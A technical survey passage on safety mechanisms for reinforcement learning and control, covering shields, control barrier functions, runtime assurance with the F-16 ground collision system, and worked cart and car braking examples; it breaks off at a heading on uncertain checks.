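People often use reinforcement learning because they have no good model of the environment, so a method that requires one may seem unsuitable. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object to how much work models and advance computation require. They let the user list unsafe actions directly, and the list can be incomplete because the learner is supposed to generalise from it.

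This saves effort, but only the actions on the list are certain to be blocked. If a user lists the cart's actions that cause a crash at the next step, the list is equivalent to the naive check, which lets the cart reach (10, 4). The user needs a model to identify the earlier actions that make a crash unavoidable, because that depends on what happens after them.

In reply to the objection, Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some approximate model is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. They add that the model can be coarse, since it needs to cover only what matters for safety. The tank's model contains nothing about energy, and the car's shield does not need the car's exact position.

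Even a coarse model takes skill to write. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say that shields are rarely used because few tools connect them to standard learning software and because modelling takes effort and expertise. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects shields to this software, and they provide automatically generated models for a family of grid worlds. For other problems, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a state in the model.

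### What makes a coarse model sound

A coarse model supports the guarantee if it includes everything the real system can do. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a precise version of this condition for systems with continuous states. It divides the states into cells. For every state in a cell, every action and every disturbance, the cell that contains the real next state must be among the next cells the model allows for that cell and action. A cell counts as harmful if any state in it is harmful. Every real run then has a matching run in the model, so if the shield keeps all the model's runs safe, it keeps the real ones safe too.

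In the cart example, a coarser model makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the shield receives the exact speed but the position only to within a pair (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). The pair 10 or 11 counts as harmful because position 11 is harmful. A sound model includes the outcomes for both positions in a pair, and the deletion algorithm then keeps 36 of the 45 states that the exact model kept. The cart can no longer stop at position 10, for example, but it is still safe on a run of any length.

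Suppose the modeller simplifies further and treats every pair as its lower position. When the cart is at (5, 2), the model places it at 4, predicts that accelerating will lead to (7, 3), and permits this because a cart at (7, 3) can still stop. The real cart reaches (8, 3). Even if it then brakes, it moves to 10 and then to 11. The simplification omits a step that the cart can take, although the model now has fewer transitions and looks more precise.

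In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield permits every action from then on. The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, and it offers no partial protection in others.

Sensors may also leave the system's state uncertain. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, a 2025 paper, handles this by computing the winning region over beliefs about the state. The shield permits an action only if every belief that could result is also in that region.

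### Larger models and changing rules

The size of the game limits what an exact shield can cover. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Dropping features that don't affect safety greatly reduces this computation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

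Rules about smooth movement make shields harder to compute because checking a limit on acceleration, for example, requires the last few positions. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) therefore include past positions in the state. They prove that a rule about the k-th derivative of position can require a shield to store k positions, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with k. To reduce the computation, they solve the lower-order limits first and discard histories from which those limits can no longer be guaranteed before they consider the next derivative. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, this took 24 seconds, while the same computation without discarding histories did not finish within a minute. With a wider range of speeds and slightly looser limits, neither method finished within a minute.

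Another way to reduce the computation is to give each agent its own shield, but this rules out some safe behaviour. Suppose two robots may cross a junction only one at a time. A joint shield can let either robot cross while the other waits. Separate shields that cannot coordinate must permanently forbid one robot to cross, because otherwise both might cross at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss in an earlier method for splitting a joint shield, where the separate shields are in general strictly more conservative than the joint one.

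Corsi and colleagues deal with rules that change during the run. Their robot sees only nearby obstacles, so it may face a new rule at every step. They compute one shield per cell in advance, and at run time they permit only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. Computing a separate shield for every combination of blocked cells would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games even on their coarsest grid, where the visible area has 400 cells.

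This can leave a state with no permitted action, as happened with the two rules about replying to a customer and closing the ticket. Running the deletion algorithm again on the remaining transitions fixes this and gives exactly the shield for the combined rule. The advance computation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. The computation at each step took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than starting afresh. Since a step in the robot's model lasts only 0.1 seconds, the slower cases would not keep up with the robot in real time.

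An obstacle might also appear just beyond the visible area, so the shield treats everything out of sight as blocked. The robot keeps using its old shield until a new one covers its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe and always leaves it an action, as long as the obstacles don't move. In some simulations, the robot stopped making progress.

### Shields from proofs

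When there are too many states to list, or infinitely many, a proof can replace the deletion algorithm. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes an invariant and the permitted actions, then proves exclusion, preservation and existence with the help of a theorem prover. One example is a train that must stop before a point e. The invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, where x is the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. This is the continuous counterpart of the cart's formula.

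The method also partly addresses the objection about models, because the model can contain unknown quantities. If the real braking rate is uncertain, the shield starts with a cautious bound and tightens it as measurements arrive. The expert must also prove that better knowledge never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe. Because measurements are noisy, the final guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. It also requires the form of the model, including the kind of noise, to be correct.

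Feng and colleagues tested these shields on trains, on a robot looking for a bridge at night and on aircraft avoiding a collision. Shielded learners never crashed, while unshielded ones crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, depending on the task. Learners also earned more reward when their shields updated their bounds than when the shields kept the initial ones. In the aircraft task, the average return was 6.6 with updating, 4.5 without it and 6.7 for the unshielded learner. The robot needed the updates to succeed, because without them its shield could never take the position of the bridge into account. Shielding increased training time by at most 15%.

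## Keeping a continuous system in its safe set: control barrier functions

A shield tests the state that an action would lead to. A real car's position and speed change continuously, so it has no next state to test. It also has infinitely many states, so the deletion algorithm cannot list them. Control engineers instead test which direction the state is moving at each moment.

The safe set C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} contains the states x where a function h is non-negative. The edge of C consists of the states where h(x) = 0. C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C.

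### Nagumo's condition

Write x' for the rate of change of the state and h' for the resulting rate of change of h, which equals ∇h(x)·x'. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that C is forward invariant if and only if

h'(x) ≥ 0 at every state x with h(x) = 0.

The condition means that the velocity at the edge of C must point into the set or run along the edge (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025, *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*). A trajectory can leave C only by crossing the edge outward, which the condition rules out. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) notes that several mathematicians later rediscovered the result independently.

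The theorem assumes that h is smooth and that its gradient ∇h is nonzero everywhere on the edge. Without the second assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose a point moves along a line with x' = 1, and let h = −x³, so C contains the numbers up to 0. Then h' = −3x², which is 0 at the edge, and the condition holds. The point still moves past 0 and out of C.

### From the edge to the whole set

For a system with a controller, the standard model is

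x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state moves without any input, u is the input, and g describes the input's effect. U is the set of inputs that the motors or brakes can deliver. The rate h' now depends on the input as well: h'(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

If a filter enforced Nagumo's condition only at the edge of the safe set, the computer running it would hardly ever catch the state exactly there, because the edge has no volume (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). If it did, it would have to go from no intervention to full intervention instantly. Some earlier methods required h' ≥ 0 throughout the set. That is safe but much too strict, because h can then never fall, and a car could never move closer to a wall.

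The modern condition allows h to fall, but only slowly when the state is close to the edge. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing C, some input u in U satisfies

h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, which the designer chooses. At the edge, the right-hand side is 0 and the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition. If α(h) = ch for a positive number c, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−ct), so a trajectory that starts with h above 0 never reaches the edge. Outside C, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so h has to rise. This moves the state back towards the set if a disturbance has pushed it out.

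Ames and colleagues' version of the invariance theorem assumes that f and g are locally Lipschitz (near any state, they change at most in proportion to the change in state), that h is a control barrier function, and that ∇h is not zero on the edge of C. Under these assumptions, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose input satisfies the inequality at every state makes C forward invariant. Conversely, they show that if C is closed and bounded, ∇h is not zero on its edge, and some controller keeps the system in C, then h is a control barrier function on C. So in principle the inequality does not rule out any such set that a controller could keep safe.

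The four conditions for step checks also apply here. The run must start with h ≥ 0, and C must not contain harmful states. The theorem provides preservation, and the definition of a control barrier function includes existence by requiring a suitable input at every state.

### The filter that changes the input least

Suppose an existing controller, which may be unsafe, proposes the input k(x). The filter applies the input u that solves

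minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program: the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Computers can solve such problems fast enough to repeat the calculation at every moment. If the inputs have no limits, the solution has a formula. When k(x) satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it through. Otherwise, let s be the amount by which it falls short and let w = ∇h(x)·g(x). The filter then applies k(x) + s·wᵀ/‖w‖², the nearest input for which the inequality just holds.

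Ames and colleagues also add the controller's goal as a soft constraint, which the program may violate subject to a penalty. When the goal conflicts with safety, the controller sacrifices progress towards the goal to keep the system safe.

### A braking car

A car at position p = 5 drives at speed v = 4 towards a wall at position 10. The input u is the car's acceleration, so p' = v and v' = u, and u must stay between −2 and 2.

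The obvious choice for h, the distance to the wall 10 − p, fails because, like the naive check on the cart, it does not include the speed. Its rate of change is h' = −v, which does not contain u. With α(h) = h, the inequality is v ≤ 10 − p. At (5, 4) this holds for every input, so the filter leaves the input unchanged. If the controller accelerates at 2, then after 0.16 seconds the car is at about 5.68 with speed 4.32, and the inequality is about to fail. No input can restore it directly, and even under full braking the car would travel another 4.68, to 10.35, which is past the wall.

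Braking at 2 from speed v takes a distance of v²/4. So let

h = 10 − p − v²/4,

the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At (5, 4), h = 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. The rate of change is

h' = −v − (v/2)u,

which is −4 − 2u at speed 4. With α(h) = h, the filter requires −4 − 2u ≥ −1, or u ≤ −1.5. If the controller proposes to accelerate, the filter brakes at 1.5 instead. If the controller proposes to brake at 1.8, the filter leaves the input alone.

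The brakes can always deliver what the filter demands. For any positive speed, the inequality rearranges to

u ≤ −2 + 2h/v.

Since h ≥ 0 in the safe set, the right-hand side is never below −2, so full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set. The table gives the bound at a few states.

| Position, speed | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| (5, 3) | 2.75 | −0.17 |
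| (5, 4) | 1 | −1.5 |
| (8, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| (6, 4) | 0 | −2 |

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At (5, 4), the car must brake at 1.75 or more if α(h) = h/2. If α(h) = 4h, it only has to avoid accelerating there, and the hard braking comes later. Hobbs and colleagues use the same h, apart from scaling, in their example of a car and a wall. When the car is standing still or reversing, they use the distance to the wall instead.

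The state (10, 0) shows why the theorem requires a continuous controller. There v = 0, so h' = 0 for every u, and the inequality allows a car touching the wall to accelerate into it. But at nearby edge states with a small positive speed, the inequality allows only full braking. A controller that accelerates at (10, 0) would have to jump from full braking to acceleration, so it would not be continuous and the theorem does not cover it.

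### The same induction in discrete steps

For a system that moves in steps, a bound on the next value of h replaces the bound on its rate of change. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which every state in C must have an input with

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If the controller always applies such an input, safety follows by the same induction as for the earlier step checks. The run starts with h ≥ 0. If h ≥ 0 now, the next value of h is at least (1 − γ)h, which is also at least 0. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) applies this bound repeatedly to show that after k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. The proof needs no assumptions about gradients or continuity.

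With γ = 1, the condition is h(next) ≥ 0, so the next state must be in C. The cart check used this condition with h = 10 − D, where D is the cart's stopping position. A smaller γ makes the check intervene earlier. At (3, 2), for example, D = 4 and h = 6. Accelerating leads to (6, 3), where h = 1, which passes for γ = 1 but not for γ = ½, which requires h to be at least 3. Holding the speed gives h = 4, which passes for both values. Braking leaves h unchanged, so it passes for every γ.

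In discrete time, the next value of h may not be linear in the input. Finding the nearest permitted input may then be harder than solving the quadratic program used in the continuous version.

### When the input acts only through a later derivative

The function 10 − p has relative degree two, which means that the input first appears in its second derivative. Most limits on a robot's position have this feature, because motors produce forces and forces change the speed first. One can look for a better function, as with the stopping distance, or apply the barrier condition twice. For the second method, define

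ψ = h' + ah

for some positive a, and require ψ' ≥ −bψ for some positive b. This second inequality contains the input. It keeps ψ from becoming negative, and ψ ≥ 0 means that h' ≥ −ah, which in turn keeps h from becoming negative. Both h and ψ must be non-negative at the start. Ames and colleagues show how to choose the constants for any relative degree, and describe simulations in which the two-legged robot DURUS walked across stepping stones. Two such functions kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that it landed on the next stone.

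*High-order Barrier Functions* (Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, 2021) extends the method to systems whose relative degree changes from state to state. The extended method also drives the state back to the safe set after a disturbance.

Applying the condition twice does not account for input limits. For the car with h = 10 − p and a = b = 1, ψ is 1 at (5, 4), and the condition requires u ≤ −3. The brakes can deliver only 2, although the car could still stop in time. To respect the limit at every position from 0 to 10, a must be at most about 0.45. The car may then pass position 5 at no more than 2.2, half the speed that the stopping-distance formula permits.

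### Input limits and the search for h

With limited inputs, the hard part is finding a function whose set is controlled invariant, and Hobbs and colleagues call identifying a large set of this kind the key challenge of the method. The quadratic program has no solution at some states if the set is too large, as with 10 − p, and the filter forbids much safe behavior if the set is too small.

Ames and colleagues describe how to construct h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve. At each state, h is the smallest safety margin the system would have if it carried out the manoeuvre from there. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall and the manoeuvre is full braking, so h is exactly 10 − p − v²/4. Most systems have no such formula. Runtime assurance avoids the need for one by simulating a backup controller while the system runs. If the dynamics are polynomials, a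 program can search for a polynomial h by writing the required inequalities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Engineers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way.

A robot in a cluttered room also has to work out where the obstacles are. Bahati and colleagues compute h from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, with h = 0 on every obstacle's surface and a negative source term in the free space between them. The solution is smooth and positive in free space, and its gradient is non-zero at the surfaces, as the invariance theorem requires. The distance to the nearest obstacle, a more obvious choice, has kinks. The researchers ran the method in real time on four-legged and humanoid robots among moving obstacles. This h depends only on the shape of the room, so the designer still has to combine it with the robot's dynamics.

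### Model error and sampling

If the road is wet and the brakes deliver a deceleration of only 1.5, the car needs a distance of 5.33 to stop from speed 4. The state (5, 4) is then unsafe, although the formula still gives h = 1. The remedy is to design for the weakest braking the car might have, or more generally to require the inequality to hold for every disturbance the model allows.

In discrete time, one can calculate how much a bounded error matters. Suppose the model's error lowers h by at most ε at each step, so that the real system satisfies only h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) − ε. Then h can become negative, but it never falls below −ε/γ, because

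(1 − γ)(−ε/γ) − ε = −ε/γ.

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, for example, h stays above −0.2. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound of this form for controllers that use a compressed description of the state. A designer can therefore move the edge of the set inward by ε/γ, as long as the smaller set is still controlled invariant.

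Sampling causes a different problem. The continuous theorem assumes that the filter acts at every instant, but a computer calculates an input and holds it until the next sample. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations …* (2024) points out that the filter certifies only the first instant of this interval. If the computer held u = −1.5 from (5, 4), h would reach 0 after 1.33 seconds, with the car at 9 and still moving at 2. If the computer held that input any longer, the car could no longer stop in time.

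The danger is greatest at states where the input does not appear in h', because the filter is inactive there. A car standing at 9.9 has h = 0.1 and h' = 0, so the filter lets it accelerate at 2. If the filter samples every 0.1 seconds, it brakes in time, but if it samples every 0.5 seconds, the car reaches 10.15 before the filter acts again. The same paper reports that sampled filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between active and inactive. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) proposes combining several barrier functions to keep the filter from becoming inactive, and derives an upper bound on the time between samples.

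### What a filter can do to the rest of the system

A filter can stop a system from reaching its goal even when the original controller would have reached it. Suppose a robot in the plane can choose its velocity freely, and its controller proposes the velocity −x, straight towards its goal at the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (3, 0). If the robot starts at (6, 0), it heads directly for the obstacle. At (4, 0), on the obstacle's surface, the controller proposes the velocity (−4, 0), and the nearest permitted velocity is (0, 0). The robot therefore approaches this point and stays there, so it remains safe but never reaches the goal. If it starts slightly to one side, it slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal.

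*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses such unwanted resting points for controllers that would always reach the goal without the filter. The points lie only on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the motion the controller commands. If each point is either stable or a saddle, which only exceptional trajectories approach, then a single bounded obstacle in the plane produces an odd number of them, and so at least one. If there is only one, as in the example, it is a saddle, and a small disturbance frees the robot. If there are three, one is stable, and every trajectory that comes close converges to it. Choosing a different α does not remove these points, and for one non-convex obstacle, stable ones exist whichever stabilising controller the designer picks.

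Trajectories can also circle forever or grow without bound. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that orbits on the surface of a spherical obstacle. They prove that in the plane, taking α(h) = ch with c large enough rules out such cycles. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, then for any bounded region of safe starting states, a large enough c also keeps all trajectories from that region bounded. If the edge is unbounded, it may be impossible to keep all trajectories both safe and bounded. Every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set in which any controller that keeps the system there sends some trajectories to infinity.

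Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study variables that the barrier function leaves out. Their simplest example has three state variables:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u, x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The filter must keep x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, the controller stabilises the system both for a = −1 and for a = 1. With the filter, everything stays bounded for a = −1, but for a = 1, x₃ diverges while x₁ remains non-negative. Since x₁ has relative degree two, the filter applies the barrier condition twice, and with the chosen constants it keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is therefore also non-negative, so for a = 1, x₃' is at least x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows at least exponentially under any input the filter permits.

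Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use this filter when a = 1. In their simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the filter similarly kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. If the cart's track has an end, the exclusion condition was incomplete, because the safe set contained states in which the cart had run off the track. One remedy is to add a constraint that stabilises the omitted variables. In the three-variable example, this works once a second input acts on x₃. For the cart, it worked with one input when the constants in the barrier condition were 10, but not when they were 2.

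*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests that a designer can run in advance for linear systems with one linear safety limit. The filtered system switches between two linear modes, depending on whether the filter is active. If the matrix of the active mode has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories are unbounded. The paper also gives conditions under which every trajectory converges to the goal, and a way to design the original controller to meet them. In a simulation of a mid-size aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, a controller that met the conditions worked with the filter as intended.

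Testing each mode separately does not show that the whole system is stable. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) discusses a system whose state diverges because it keeps switching between two modes, even though each mode is stable. The paper's remedy is a controller that satisfies the safety limit by itself, so the filter never has to act. Even a filtered system that converges may lose its robustness guarantees. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a standard filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within its limits and still brought it to the desired state. But the filter changed the dynamics whenever it was active, so the original controller's guaranteed robustness margins, the amount of error it can tolerate before becoming unstable, no longer applied.

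## Runtime assurance: defining safety by a backup that still works

When nobody has found a barrier function, engineers can use runtime assurance. A state counts as safe if, in simulation, a trusted controller can take over from that state and bring the system to safety.

### Two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture has a primary controller, a backup controller and a switch between them. The primary controller does the actual job and may be a neural network, a human pilot or any software too complicated to verify. The backup controller only has to bring the system to a backup set, a small set of harmless states, and keep it there. In a car, it can brake to a stop. Hobbs and colleagues list other backup sets, such as circles where an aeroplane can loiter and orbits that keep a spacecraft clear of its neighbours.

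The switch keeps the following property true:

*From the current state, the backup controller can reach the backup set within N steps without causing harm, whatever the environment does.*

The states with this property form a controlled invariant set. If the backup needs at most N steps to reach the backup set from the current state, it needs at most N − 1 after the first step. A system already in the backup set can stay there.

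### One cycle of the check

Each time the primary controller proposes an action, the check takes four steps:

1. Use the model to find every state that the action could lead to.
2. From each of these states, simulate the backup controller for N steps.
3. Test whether every simulated run avoids harm and ends in the backup set.
4. If they all do, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, let the backup controller act.

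For the cart from the earlier sections, the backup controller brakes at every step, and the backup set contains the states in which the cart is stopped at position 10 or below. Simulating four steps of braking is enough, because the top speed is 4. Suppose the cart is at (6, 3) and the primary controller proposes holding the speed. The cart would move to (9, 3), and braking from there would take it to (11, 2), past the limit. The check therefore rejects the proposal and brakes, taking the cart to (8, 2). This matches the result from the stopping-distance formula, which the simulation does not use.

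Now suppose a gust may push the cart one extra position in any step when it moves. At (6, 2), holding the speed leads to (8, 2) or, with a gust, to (9, 2). From (8, 2), the cart can brake and stop by 10 even if another gust comes. From (9, 2), another gust would take it to 11 even while braking. The check rejects the proposal because the backup might fail from one of the two possible states. When there are too many outcomes to simulate separately, a program can compute a region that contains all of them and test that instead.

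### Why a safe choice always remains

The check approves an action only after finding a backup plan that works from wherever the action leads. If the computer stores that plan, a safe action is already available when the next cycle begins. If the next proposed action passes the check, its backup plan replaces the stored one. If it fails, the system carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest. Once the plan has brought the system to the backup set, the backup controller keeps it there.

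By induction, a system that starts with a valid plan has one in every cycle. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and it is the existence condition for this kind of check. At (6, 3), for example, the cart's stored plan is to brake three times, passing through (8, 2) and (9, 1) and stopping at (9, 0). After the first braking step, the remaining two still form a valid plan. If there are gusts, the plan must work for every gust the model allows.

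The stored plan also allows the backup controller to be unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can be a neural network or an optimisation program that sometimes finds no answer, as long as a trusted monitor tests each plan it produces. When it fails to produce a plan that passes, the system follows the last one that did. In one of their simulations, a spacecraft had to keep about half a kilometre away from another. An optimiser searched for backup plans that ended on safe orbits, which the spacecraft could follow without using its thrusters.

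### Sets computed in advance and sets tested by simulation

Engineers compute an explicit safe set before the system runs, as with a shield or a barrier function. An implicit safe set is defined only by a test that simulates the backup from one state at a time.

Checking a state against an explicit set takes only a lookup or a function evaluation, but computing the set takes much longer. Derajić's dissertation reports that the exact calculation for a robot takes too long to repeat whenever the robot sees new surroundings, and that the usual solvers, which divide the states into a grid, can handle only models with few dimensions. Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the result for systems with up to 13 state variables. Each network predicts only a nonnegative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Prediction errors therefore cannot place a known obstacle inside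 the safe set, but they can cause the set to include states from which the robot can no longer avoid one.

A simulation needs no such calculation, and when the surroundings change, one only has to update the model. However, the computer has to simulate the backup in every cycle.

The largest explicit set includes every state from which some escape exists, whereas an implicit set includes only the states that this particular backup can rescue. If a car's backup can only brake, the check will slow the car for an obstacle it could have swerved around. Adding a swerve to the backup makes the set larger. For complicated systems, however, the explicit sets that engineers can compute are often much smaller than the largest one, so the simulated test may be more permissive. Hobbs and colleagues compared both kinds of switch on a vehicle approaching a wall, where the exact set is known, and found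 that the two behaved almost identically.

People can inspect the proof for an explicit set before the system is used, whereas with simulation they must trust a new prediction in each cycle, and predictions get less accurate further into the future. A simulation that checks the state only at certain moments may also miss a brief violation between them, unless the designer adds a margin. Designers can combine the two methods by computing a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the simulations.

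### Searching for a backup plan

A Simplex switch either accepts an action or hands over to the backup, which can make the ride rough. A predictive safety filter looks for the smallest change that keeps some backup plan available. If a is the proposed action and F is the model, the filter chooses actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² subject to xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), no xᵢ harmful, and x_N in the backup set,

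where x₀ is the current state. It carries out u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. The old solution without u₀, followed by an action that stays in the backup set, satisfies the new constraints, so the problem always has a solution if the model is exact. If the model has bounded errors, the designer tightens the constraints enough for the old plan to remain valid.

Without gusts, a cart at (6, 2) cannot safely accelerate, because it would reach (9, 3) and then position 11. A Simplex switch would brake, whereas a predictive filter would hold the speed because that is the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The filter can also find an escape that no fixed manoeuvre provides, but it must solve an optimisation problem every cycle. If the solver runs out of time, the system has to follow the stored plan.

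Model predictive shielding applies the simulated test to reinforcement learning. The learned policy selects an action, and the shield simulates that action followed by a backup policy. Often one part of the backup policy steers the system close to a resting point and another part holds it there. Unlike shields computed from finite models, this shield doesn't need a list of states in advance, so it also suits robots with continuous motion. But if the backup policy is weak, the shield blocks many actions that a precomputed shield would allow.

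### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, for example because the pilot has fainted or become disoriented. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

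The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The computer continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety buffer. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

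In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

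Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. These totals leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary activations, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The often-quoted 98 percent is the share of past accidents that the designers aimed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, before the system entered service.

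Unnecessary activations worried the designers because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust. In a 1995 study to set a threshold for nuisance activations, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. This limits how large the safety buffers can be. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

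The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it relies on has failed. Pilots can also override it. A proof of the switching invariant would have to exclude all these cases.

An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in May 2023 had partly lost electrical power eleven seconds after takeoff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the navigation system and Auto GCAS both failed within half a minute. The pilot, flying in cloud with instruments that showed the wrong attitude, became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet. Auto GCAS is meant for this kind of situation, but the fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled this backup.

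### What has to be verified

The guarantee does not depend on the primary controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety proof. They do have to verify the rest:

- **The backup.** It must avoid harm from every state the check accepts, and must be able to keep the system in the backup set. If the backup only proposes plans, the program that tests them needs this verification instead.
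- **The switch.** It must carry out the check correctly, and no command may reach the motors without passing through it.
- **The prediction model.** It must include everything the real system could do while the backup is in control, and allow for errors in the sensors.
- **The timing.** The check must finish before the action is due, and the backup must take over as quickly as the simulation assumes.

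A short delay in switching to the backup can break the guarantee. Suppose the cart is at (3, 2), again without gusts, and the primary controller proposes to accelerate. This passes the simulation check because the cart can still stop after reaching (6, 3). But if the backup takes over one step late and the primary controller accelerates again, the cart reaches (10, 4) and can't avoid a crash. The simulation therefore has to include the delay and the worst action the primary controller could take during it.

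The primary controller must also be unable to interfere with the check, for example by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time. Engineers can verify the parts separately if they state what each part assumes and guarantees, and confirm that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller. If the backup keeps taking over, the system may stay safe without getting its work done.

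### Systems without a trustworthy backup

One objection is that many systems have no trustworthy backup. If a simple controller could handle every situation, engineers could use it alone, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance in that case.

However, a backup has a much easier task than the primary controller. Braking to a stop, for example, is far simpler than driving through a city. The backup can also be an unverified program, because the system can store plans that have passed the test. The system still needs a backup set and a model accurate enough for the path to that set.

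Some systems have no such set. An aeroplane can circle only until it runs out of fuel, so if the state includes fuel, the backup has to end with a landing. If the backup set is safe only for a limited time, the guarantee holds only for that time. For a software agent, the obvious backup is to stop, which may leave a task half finished.

Good backups can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft has one backup to avoid the ground and another to keep it out of forbidden airspace. If both are needed at once, a switch that handles the most urgent danger first may pull the aircraft up into the forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that chooses a manoeuvre to avoid all the dangers together, if possible. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin built such a system for collisions with the ground and with other aircraft. It needs a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft. In *Congressional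 report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the Air Force Research Laboratory said the lack of a suitable link was the only technical gap that kept the system out of service.

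## What survives when outcomes or checks are uncertain

The checks described so far keep a system safe whatever its environment does, provided the model is right. If every action carries a small chance of harm, the deletion algorithm behind exact shields removes every state, so no such check exists. A check may also be unreliable, for example when a language model judges each action and sometimes misses a harmful one. In both cases, one can still try to limit the probability of harm over the whole run.

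### How small risks accumulate

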